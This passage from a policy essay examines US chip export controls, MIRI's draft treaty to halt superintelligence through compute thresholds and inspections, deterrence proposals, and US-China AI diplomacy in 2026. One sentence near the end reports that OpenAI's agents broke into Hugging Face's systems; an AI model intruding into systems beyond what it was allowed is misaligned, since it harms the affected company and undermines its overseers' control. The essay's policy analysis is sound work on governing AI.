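| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance; inspectors approve and monitor it |
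| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, to train an existing model further | Ban |

A technical body could grant exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

These limits are low. DeepSeek's $6 million training run for V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed maximum. At DeepSeek's prices, the ban would cover runs costing more than roughly $2 million. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them much further or build successors on the same scale.

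Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They call their proposed limits guesses and deliberately set them low, since a limit that is too high might allow an irreversible mistake. States have accepted limits below their existing strength before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

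Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce the thresholds. Each member would have 120 days to find and declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and to place it in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. That many chips running continuously would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Companies would keep ownership of their chips and could still run existing models for customers.

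Inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does. The cables would have to be far slower than the links in the first chips Nvidia made for China, since DeepSeek trained V3 on those chips. Inspectors could also monitor power use and rerun samples of the declared work. They would need continuous physical access at first, because today's chips cannot securely report how they are used. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that can. A facility would have to switch off its chips if inspectors could not verify what it was doing.

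Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. By their figures, 100 H100s could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. This is a gap in enforcement, but the low threshold makes it less dangerous. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so investigators would have some time to find it before it matched even GPT-4's scale.

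That margin would disappear if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the hidden cluster could match the results of a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about six weeks. A single discovery can also save as much computation as several ordinary ones combined. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

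The draft therefore restricts research as well. Members would control or ban work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Scientists could still develop specialised systems for tasks such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs. American law provides a partial precedent. Since 1946, it has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it.

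Restricting research is the least convincing part of the plan. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so the authorities would depend on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also say they dislike restricting research and would avoid it if limits on chips were enough.

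### China as a founding member

Current export controls aim to keep chips away from China. Under the draft agreement, China and the United States would instead be the founding members and run the treaty together. They would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree, and each could veto decisions by the technical body.

The restrictions would apply to American companies at home. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company from training a modest model in Texas, and an American inspector could stop a Chinese company from doing so in Hangzhou.

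The draft uses the vocabulary of American export law but changes how it applies to China.

| | American controls, December 2026 | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI chips to a buyer in China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of approval, with tracking |
| Chipmaking equipment to China | Licence for listed equipment | Only if the US and China both approve |
| Advanced AI chips to countries outside the agreement | Depends on the destination and customer | Presumption of denial |
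| Large training runs in the United States | No limit | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Who can change the rules | The US government | The US and China jointly |

The row on chipmaking equipment is the exception to this reversal. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines than about chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for much longer. A country might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. Washington could use its vote to keep advanced lithography machines out of China, as it tries to do now, even while Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best chips for monitored data centres.

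Taiwan is an awkward case because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims the island as part of China. Scher and colleagues suggest Taiwan could follow the treaty's rules without signing it, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including by accepting international inspections.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The two founders, the United States and China, would be hard to force to do this. The draft permits sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone who seems to be building superintelligence, but both countries have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as installing switches that let the two governments shut down each other's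 clusters, or putting important data centres in third countries that could seize them.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which is a fundamental objection for people who want the U.S. to keep that lead. They reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism than a treaty would. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, control might rest with between one and ten people, and that a halt would prevent anyone, including the Chinese Communist Party, from gaining that power.

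The reply addresses the future that Amodei fears most, but not the surveillance that is already possible. The Chinese government could keep running existing models, some of which can read and sort large numbers of private messages. The draft would also require governments to monitor data centres and track researchers, which an authoritarian state could easily abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose containing it with narrow powers, shared control and public reporting.

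### Enforcing a halt without every country

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed, another government might stay out and build superintelligence itself. In an essay on this objection, MIRI argues that a coalition holding the chips and the factories could stop that government.

The argument is that a few companies control the supply of AI chips, so their home countries could restrict it together. Besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. If all these companies' home countries and China formed a coalition, they could refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside it. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete. Outsiders might still rent computing power from data centres inside the coalition, but inspectors would already be monitoring those.

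Because researchers could move abroad, member countries would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. They would also pay former AI developers to do safer work. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing power and help with the cost of inspections. Those that stayed out would face trade restrictions, including bans on importing their AI services. If a government still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or destroying the hardware.

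MIRI concedes that this would not remove all the danger. Companies outside the treaty could undercut those inside it, which would then lobby their own governments to leave. A member might secretly move its research to a country that had not joined. Outsiders could also improve their training methods enough to need far fewer chips, although MIRI expects this to take many years for a country with little computing power.

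The essay compares the problem to nuclear weapons in North Korea and Iran, which are mixed precedents. Sabotage and military strikes have set back Iran's programme, but North Korea built its bombs despite severe sanctions. The world has lived with a nuclear North Korea, whereas by MIRI's own reasoning a single superintelligence could kill everyone. The coalition does have one advantage with chips, because a country that is cut off has to keep replacing the ones it has.

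The argument also requires China to join the coalition. MIRI says that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make the most advanced AI hardware. That is plausible, but China already makes some notable AI chips, so the essay gives no reason to think that the United States and its allies could use export controls to impose a halt on China.

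### What halt advocates say about today's controls

A person can support export restrictions as part of a treaty without supporting the current US controls. The treaty would bar everyone from training more powerful models, and its members would withhold chips from countries that had not accepted that rule. American companies may now train whatever they like while the government tries to keep China from doing the same. Someone who fears superintelligence no matter who builds it therefore needs a further reason to support the current controls.

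Part of that reason is preparation. Scher and colleagues recommend steps that governments could take before there is any treaty, including these:

- Find out where the world's AI chips are, including those that smugglers have moved, and begin tracking them.
- Develop chips that can confirm their own location and report what kind of work they are doing.
- Keep advanced chipmaking within a small group of countries, and coordinate their export controls.
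- Set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and work with China on tests for whether a model could help to make biological weapons.
- Share the locations of large data centres with other countries that have advanced AI, and avoid building secret ones.

The first three would also suit advocates who want to stay ahead in AI. The last is harder to reconcile with that goal, because disclosing data centre locations to a rival also shows it what to attack.

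Scher and colleagues also sketch how diplomacy might develop, as an illustration rather than a forecast. The two governments would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would later exchange confidential information about their most dangerous systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would agree to binding limits only after testing inspection methods together. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the full treaty does not exist, but warn that waiting could make inspection harder. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable of helping much to build superintelligence. Models have since become better at AI research. If they become good enough, inspectors will have to check what companies use their models for as well as what they train, which is much harder.

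The best evidence that MIRI supports actual American controls is its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), in which MIRI expressed "general support" for the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system as a way to improve national security and reduce catastrophic risk. MIRI also wanted officials to consider how the rule could contribute to a coordinated pause, and suggested changes to how much computing power the rule allowed each country. The response is dated 14 May, the day after the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

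MIRI did support export controls, but the system it endorsed was much closer to its own plan than the controls that remain. That system applied worldwide and could have helped show where the chips were, whereas the remaining controls mainly target China. Scher and colleagues cite the American controls as a precedent showing that such restrictions are practical, but citing them does not mean endorsing their purpose.

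In its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, submitted to the US government, MIRI also discussed maintaining the country's technological lead alongside coordinating with China. It said its recommendations would make sense whatever officials thought about the risk of extinction. The later draft treaty would give up that lead. These positions are consistent if MIRI sees the lead as something to bargain with or to hold until a treaty is possible, but officials could follow its advice without sharing that aim.

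Other organisations that favour a halt want an international agreement too. PauseAI, a campaign group, calls for a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that they are safe. ControlAI, another campaign group, proposed measures in *A Narrow Path* (2024) intended to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Both plans would require governments to control large clusters of chips. But supporting such a plan does not imply wanting to deny chips to China while American development continues, so these proposals are not evidence that either group supports the present policy.

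Export controls make a later treaty more difficult because they lead to smuggling, and smuggled chips would be the hardest for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Inspectors could trace most legal purchases through sales records. Without controls, China would have more chips, but fewer of them would be hidden. Advocates of a halt have to decide whether it matters more to limit China's chips or to be able to find them, and the answer depends on how soon a treaty seems likely.

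### Limits without a general halt

Some people who want to restrain AI development do not ask for a halt that could last decades. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The group has proposed a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a different proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They rejected a race to dominate the world with superintelligence because rivals would act before it succeeded. They also doubted that a moratorium would work, since militaries want some of the capabilities that make AI dangerous and a treaty without verification could not be enforced.

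Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists. If the United States seemed close to building an AI that would give it lasting control over China, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop it. They would fear domination if the project succeeded and catastrophe if the Americans lost control of the AI. They could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on the training run, then attack the power supply, and bomb the data centre if nothing else worked. American leaders would have the same options against a Chinese project. If both sides understood this, neither would gain much by trying to build such an AI.

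One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. Officials might disagree about when ordinary commercial progress had become a bid for dominance. A government could attack too early and start a war, or wait until sabotage no longer worked. MIRI's draft treaty also allows sabotage and military strikes, but its numerical thresholds would give both sides a clearer idea of what could provoke them. Unlike deterrence, such a treaty requires China's agreement in advance.

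The second part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is non-proliferation, which means limiting how many states or groups obtain a dangerous capability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments treat advanced AI chips somewhat like the material for nuclear bombs, by recording who owns them and checking that they have not moved. Their main concern here is that terrorists and other rogue actors might use AI to make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The United States and China both have reason to prevent this, just as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining enemies.

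This gives some people in AI safety a third reason to support chip controls. They can value licensing and enforcement without wanting a large American lead or a general halt. But their reason does not justify every restriction on China, because a chip in a known, well-guarded Chinese data centre is much less likely to reach a terrorist than one a smuggler sold without a record. The third part of the strategy is closer to the position of those who want an American lead. It calls on the United States to strengthen its economy and armed forces, partly by making more advanced chips at home in case it loses access to Taiwan's.

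A proposed treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would apply the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to AI. Under the NPT, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries access to advanced chips if they kept the chips secure and allowed inspections. Countries that refused would have trouble buying them.

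The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so an agreement on this scale is possible. But it has failed to keep four countries from building nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but withdrew before building them. Four failures in more than half a century may be tolerable if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability in few hands, but Scher and colleagues do not think that record would be tolerable for superintelligence, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

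The NPT model also does not settle what the strongest countries may do. The five nuclear powers still have their weapons, and the United States and China would be the obvious candidates for a similar status in an agreement on chips. Lead advocates could accept such a treaty because it could let the United States keep its lead. Halt advocates could welcome its registers and inspections, but would still want limits on the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

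## Whether the controls help or hurt a deal with China

Amodei wants to negotiate with China from a position of strength, and MIRI wants China as a founding member of a treaty, so both would eventually need Beijing's consent. Some people who share their fears about AI oppose the chip controls because they expect the controls to make that consent harder to get. These critics tend to want an international pause, as halt advocates do, but the two groups disagree about what would persuade China to accept one.

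### The objection from within AI safety

Even if the US and Chinese governments both came to believe that superintelligence would be disastrous, each might keep building it for fear that the other would. A government that wants a pause has to persuade its rival that it would keep its word, and hostile acts make that harder, especially in AI. Since 2022 the US government has tried to hold back Chinese AI while American companies build as fast as they can. If an American president now proposed that both countries stop, Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the proposal was another attempt to keep China behind.

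The controls may also help start the race their supporters fear. They are hard to justify unless a race is coming, so by imposing them Washington tells Beijing that it expects one. They push the two economies apart, which leaves each country with less to lose from a confrontation. They also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and a treaty that works by controlling the supply of chips would do little to constrain a country that makes its own.

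Talk of a race also affects American politics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used competition with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Amodei hopes that a lead will make safety laws easier to pass. But a politician who has spent years warning that China might win could find it awkward to vote for a delay, even if the US had a large lead.

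China is also unlikely to sign a treaty that leaves it permanently behind. Its official history describes the century before the Communist victory of 1949 as one of humiliation, when foreign powers exploited a technologically backward country, and its leaders are determined not to repeat it. They have watched China catch up in one industry after another and probably expect the same in AI. If so, they would accept a pause only if it set the same ceiling for both countries, and the larger the American lead, the more the United States would give up by agreeing. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, but by then both had spent many years and enormous sums building them.

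In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) make a similar point by imagining a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. It might make sense to run if you start half a mile from the finish and your opponent starts at mile zero, but two runners who start level would do better to call the race off. Some people object that in AI each step ahead may be worth more than the last, because better AI speeds up further progress. Goldstein and Salib reply that this most benefits a country that already has a large lead, and that near a tie the first steps are worth little and the other side can match them.

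Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese frontier AI laboratory instead of chip restrictions, so that both countries would get the most powerful systems at about the same time. Advocates of a halt could not accept this, because the laboratory would build the systems they want to stop. A close race also makes a truce more fragile in one way, because a country that cheated could take the lead with a secret project that gained it a few months. Goldstein and Salib accept that each side would worry about this. They cite New START, the American and Russian nuclear treaty, as a precedent for inspections. Inspections under that treaty broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

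The critics also question the value of an American lead. Like MIRI, they think nobody has shown that a superintelligence built in a democracy would be safe. Supporters of a lead can answer that American developers only need to be somewhat more likely than Chinese ones to build one safely, which is easier to defend than a claim that American developers will do so.

A less common objection is that the controls weaken a deterrent to war. Governments seldom embargo goods with wide civilian uses, such as oil, except against countries they treat as outlaws, and the fear of such treatment helps deter aggression. If China already suffers part of that punishment in peacetime, it has less to lose by attacking a neighbour. Supporters of the controls answer that governments have long refused to sell rocket and satellite parts to countries with which they otherwise trade normally. AI chips fall somewhere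 between oil and rocket parts. China still sells a great deal to the United States and its allies, and a war would put all those sales at risk, so the controls have probably weakened the deterrent only a little.

In *Bridge or Border*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China will leave the world less able to withstand shared threats. In another essay, *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*, she has a narrower worry, that the label damages the rest of the field. If "AI safety" includes keeping chips from China, a Chinese engineer may see a request to compare safety tests as part of the same campaign. Silicon Ranch's reply to that essay relays her anecdotes about American researchers who described their export-control work to Chinese acquaintances, expecting them to approve.

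### What supporters of the controls reply

Supporters who would welcome a pause say that a country should give up its main advantage as part of a treaty, not beforehand. They argue that China will agree to stop only if it expects to lose a race. If it could buy unlimited chips, it would be well placed to race and would have little reason to sign a treaty.

The critics answer that leverage is useful only to a government that intends to use it. The Biden administration did not impose the controls to obtain a pause, and the Trump administration has shown even less interest in one. The critics add that a deal requires both leverage and trust. The United States already has plenty of other leverage from its large economy and its alliances, but the two countries have little trust in each other, so it makes more sense to build trust. This is a fair criticism of how the government has used the controls.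 However, a later administration might want a pause, and the leverage would then be useful.

Supporters also say that the controls have already damaged relations with China. The controls have been in place since 2022, and supporters argue that China would not forget them if they ended tomorrow, so lifting them would give up the American advantage without restoring goodwill. Critics think that some goodwill would return. Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, yet by 2000 the United States had granted China permanent normal trade relations. Even if the supporters are right about old controls, their argument does not cover new ones. The government keeps tightening the rules because companies keep finding ways around them, and each change can cause a new dispute.

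The Silicon Ranch essay defends the controls differently, arguing that some institutions can restrict China while others engage with it. The US government and RAND work on the controls, while organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia talk to Chinese developers about safety. A Chinese researcher who resents the first group may still trust the second. The essay adds that some of this engagement has succeeded while the controls were in force, and that it is condescending to suppose China would take no safety measures without Western help. According to Lawfare, China does require companies that register a generative AI system to document their training data and pass tests covering 31 listed risks.

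This works fairly well for scientists and companies, but the government that imposes the controls would have to sign any treaty. The author also concedes that keeping China from building frontier models, the most capable of their day, hampers engagement unnecessarily, since those models did not yet seem dangerous. The author proposes selling China no chips but giving its companies broad access to cloud computing, with some monitoring for dangerous work. In November 2026, BIS did nearly the reverse when it left H200 sales possible but restricted remote access.

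Another reply is that an advocate in Washington cannot choose whether controls or a treaty proposal comes first. Some critics would prefer that a president propose a treaty and impose controls only if China refused, much as Western governments tied their sanctions on Russia to the invasion of Ukraine. But the controls came first, and other people decide what happens next. Keeping the controls is the better bet for an advocate who thinks that a treaty is unlikely, that controls would buy useful time without one, and that easing them would hardly change the odds of getting one. Critics think a treaty is more likely than supporters do, and they especially dispute the last belief because they fear that the controls will damage any future negotiation.

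### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each government scores outcomes from 0 (a catastrophe) to 100, and that a deal setting equal limits on both countries is worth 60 to each. Without chip controls, the two countries are evenly matched, and having no deal is worth 50 to each. Both gain 10 by signing, so both accept.

Now suppose that controls put the United States ahead, so that having no deal is worth 65 to the United States and 35 to China. China would gain 25 from an equal deal, so it wants one more than before, as supporters of the controls expect. But the United States would lose 5, so it refuses.

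Those figures leave out the danger that safety advocates care about most. Suppose that without a deal there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. The United States then has a 70% chance of getting 65, which is worth 45.5 on average. That is less than the 60 it gets from a deal, so it accepts the deal again.

| Invented situation | No deal, value to the US | No deal, value to China | Equal deal, value to each | Outcome |
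|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 50 | 50 | 60 | Both accept |
| Controls | 65 | 35 | 60 | US refuses |
| No controls, 30% risk of catastrophe | 35 | 35 | 60 | Both accept |
| Controls, 30% risk of catastrophe | 45.5 | 24.5 | 60 | Both accept |

With these numbers, the United States would accept equal terms if its officials believed the risk was above about 8%. In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that sees almost no danger would keep its lead, while one that put the risk at 30% would sign with or without controls. Convincing Washington of the danger may therefore do more to bring about a treaty than chip policy.

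The example is biased against the controls because it assumes that a deal must be equal. An equal deal is worth 120 in total. If the two governments could divide that total differently, a deal worth 75 to the United States and 45 to China would be better for both than the second row. Lead advocates hope for roughly this kind of settlement, on terms that favour the democracies. The critics think China's history rules it out.

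Controls would also help if China were ahead. If China expected 65 without a deal and the United States expected 35, China would refuse equal terms, and controls that brought the two level would make a deal possible. Supporters who say that China would race well with equal access to chips may have a case like this in mind. But American companies would start such a race with stronger models, so China would first have to overtake them.

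The example's largest omission is trust, because it assumes that both sides keep a signed deal. China might instead keep to the limits while the United States secretly breaks them, an outcome we can value at only 20 to China. If we again leave out catastrophe, China can get 50 by refusing when there are no controls, so to sign it needs to be more than 75% confident that the United States will comply. With controls it can get only 35 by refusing, so about 38% confidence is enough.

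Leverage can therefore make up for some missing trust, but the controls may also reduce trust. If they lowered China's confidence from 80% to 50%, it would still sign, but at 30% it would refuse, even though refusing would leave it far behind. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Good inspections would reduce the trust each side needs, and so would a treaty whose first steps either side could abandon with little loss.

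The example also assumes that the controls worsen China's position by 15 points. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient training have already made chips less of a chokepoint. If that continues, the controls will provide less leverage each year, but China may resent them just as much.

### How China has reacted

Chinese officials have acted as though the dispute over chips is still open. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment and memory, China banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. The US expanded its export controls again on 29 September 2025, and China responded within two weeks with wide controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and motors. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top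 Trade Expert* notes that many people in Washington saw the rare earth controls as a disproportionate escalation, while several Chinese scholars tried to explain the reasoning behind them. The two governments suspended their newest measures in a truce later that autumn.

China protested again over the restrictions of November 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's trade with other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but it also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). An obvious way for China to retaliate was to let its suspension of the 2024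 minerals ban expire as scheduled later that month.

These reactions count against the claim that the controls have already done all their diplomatic damage. They are weaker evidence that the controls damage talks about AI safety, because in their statements both ministries complained about trade, sovereignty and supply chains, and neither threatened to leave the AI dialogue.

One Chinese response is more troubling for the leverage argument. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, told the state-run Global Times for its article *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* that domestic pressure and power struggles between departments were driving American policy. Although he was speaking to a state-run newspaper, the public dispute between Bessent and Lutnick gave him good reason to say this. Pressure can produce a concession only if the other side believes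 that a concession would end it. If Chinese officials think the rules depend on who is winning an argument in Washington, they have no reason to offer anything on AI safety in return for relief.

Trump has encouraged a similar conclusion. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he suggested in an interview that week that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. China would then get the chips by waiting, whatever it did about AI safety.

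Chinese people outside government still seem interested in what American safety advocates think, despite the controls. A popular technology account on WeChat published an earnest summary of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* the day after he published it, and called him "gentle and elegant". AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) finds this surprising, given his support for the controls and the essay's harshness about the Chinese Communist Party. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby met Chinese executives and scholars who were worried about AI safety, according to Newser's *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*. He would drop the chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI from terrorists and rogue states.

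Some Chinese experts describe a gradual loss of goodwill. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026) argues that Americans increasingly see technological competition as a matter of national security and less as one of innovation. Xiao, who helps run a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was responding to a congressional report about how China acquires AI, so chip controls were only part of the complaint.

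China also built institutions for international work on AI safety while the controls were in force. By June 2025 its government was backing the China AI Safety and Development Association. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government probably did so mainly to take part in global discussions, and that its immediate priority was still innovation and economic growth. Even so, the association was a success for a group of Chinese policy experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks.

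The controls may have affected whom China works with. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this to mean the American chip controls or rules that favour a few leading models. Qian had warned about this kind of suspicion. Pakistan's government now shares it, and its vote might matter if the United States ever proposed a worldwide limit.

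### From the September dialogue to Shenzhen

The two governments had made modest agreements about AI before Trump returned to office. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings led to agreements on tariffs, a longer trade truce and better communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

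Most of the work on AI took place in September. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before the Washington summit and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, and as part of wider trade consultations.

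After the summit the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* lists the dialogue's subjects as safety, risk management, model testing and human oversight of critical decisions. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

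Four years of controls had therefore not stopped China from talking. The controls may have given China a reason to talk, since looser chip rules were among Xi's main requests that week. But China could have wanted the dialogue for its own sake, or as an easy way to look responsible. On the day Xi spoke at the White House about keeping AI under human control, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

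The White House had said that the dialogue would meet again by November. That meeting had not taken place when BIS released its new restrictions on 16 November, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute over chips might affect it. On 18 November Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. They held talks on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect.

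NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of those talks promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability". Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither the Chinese account nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips.

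The next day, Bessent went on American television and announced the most specific result of the talks. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation, however much AI contributed to the decision. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that he did not expect this to affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. The agreement covers more than the 2024 understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons. However, VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement or which operations count as major.

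Bessent's role complicates the idea that one institution can restrict China while another engages it. He led the American side of the AI talks in September, and his department directed the writing of the November rule. There was hardly any separation at the level of government, yet Xi still received him with Trump three days after the rule came out. Perhaps separation matters less than supporters of the controls suppose, or perhaps it has not mattered yet because the two sides have not discussed major concessions. A telephone line and a promise about military decisions did not require either country to give up chips or stop a training run. MIRI's treaty would require China to admit American inspectors to its data centres, and a government might agree to a telephone line with a rival it would never trust enough to sign a treaty like that.

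Nobody can tell from these events whether the controls made a deal more or less likely, because nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone without them. American policy also moved in both directions that year. Trump allowed some H200 sales in January, and his administration restricted remote access in November. Critics of the controls can therefore credit the September dialogue to the looser rules, while supporters can credit it to the pressure that remained. But Chinese companies ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. If Beijing did not much want the H200s, the offer to sell them may have created little goodwill.

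The two governments had many other reasons to stay on good terms. Their trade truce was due to run out on 10 January 2027, and both had trade deals to finish. In the NDTV article, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials blamed the latest curbs on divisions within the administration, which made Trump their best hope of preventing more. If she is right, the new rule made Xi friendlier to Trump, at least for the moment, but didn't make China any more willing to limit its AI. Officials had also arranged the Shenzhen meeting before BIS acted, and Beijing then had only three days to change its plans. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new curbs to keep testing the relationship after the summit.

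The danger from AI had also become harder to ignore. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. These events might have made the United States and China want a channel for AI incidents regardless of US policy on chips.

In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at US weapons sales to Taiwan. Critics of the chip controls would have stronger evidence if it also suspended the AI dialogue over a chip rule, and supporters would if it offered to let inspectors into its data centres in return for chips. By late November 2026 it had not publicly done either.

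## How far the controls have held back Chinese AI

Lead advocates' case for the controls depends on whether there is a large gap between American and Chinese chip supplies, and whether it produces a large gap between the two countries' best models. Halt advocates care more about what share of the world's chips someone can locate and monitor. These aims can conflict, for example when a policy cuts China's supply of chips but makes more of the trade hard to track.

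### The gap in chips

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce computing power equal to 4% of Nvidia's total that year and 2% in 2027. The figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations soon after Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025.

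McGuire used both companies' published specifications for future chips, multiplying each chip's processing performance by the number he assumed the company would make. The production numbers are the uncertain part. The 4% and 2% figures assume that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which McGuire considered very aggressive. Under his median assumption of half as many chips, Huawei's share would be below 3%, falling to 1% by 2027. Anthropic quoted the higher estimate, which was the cautious choice for a company arguing that the controls work.

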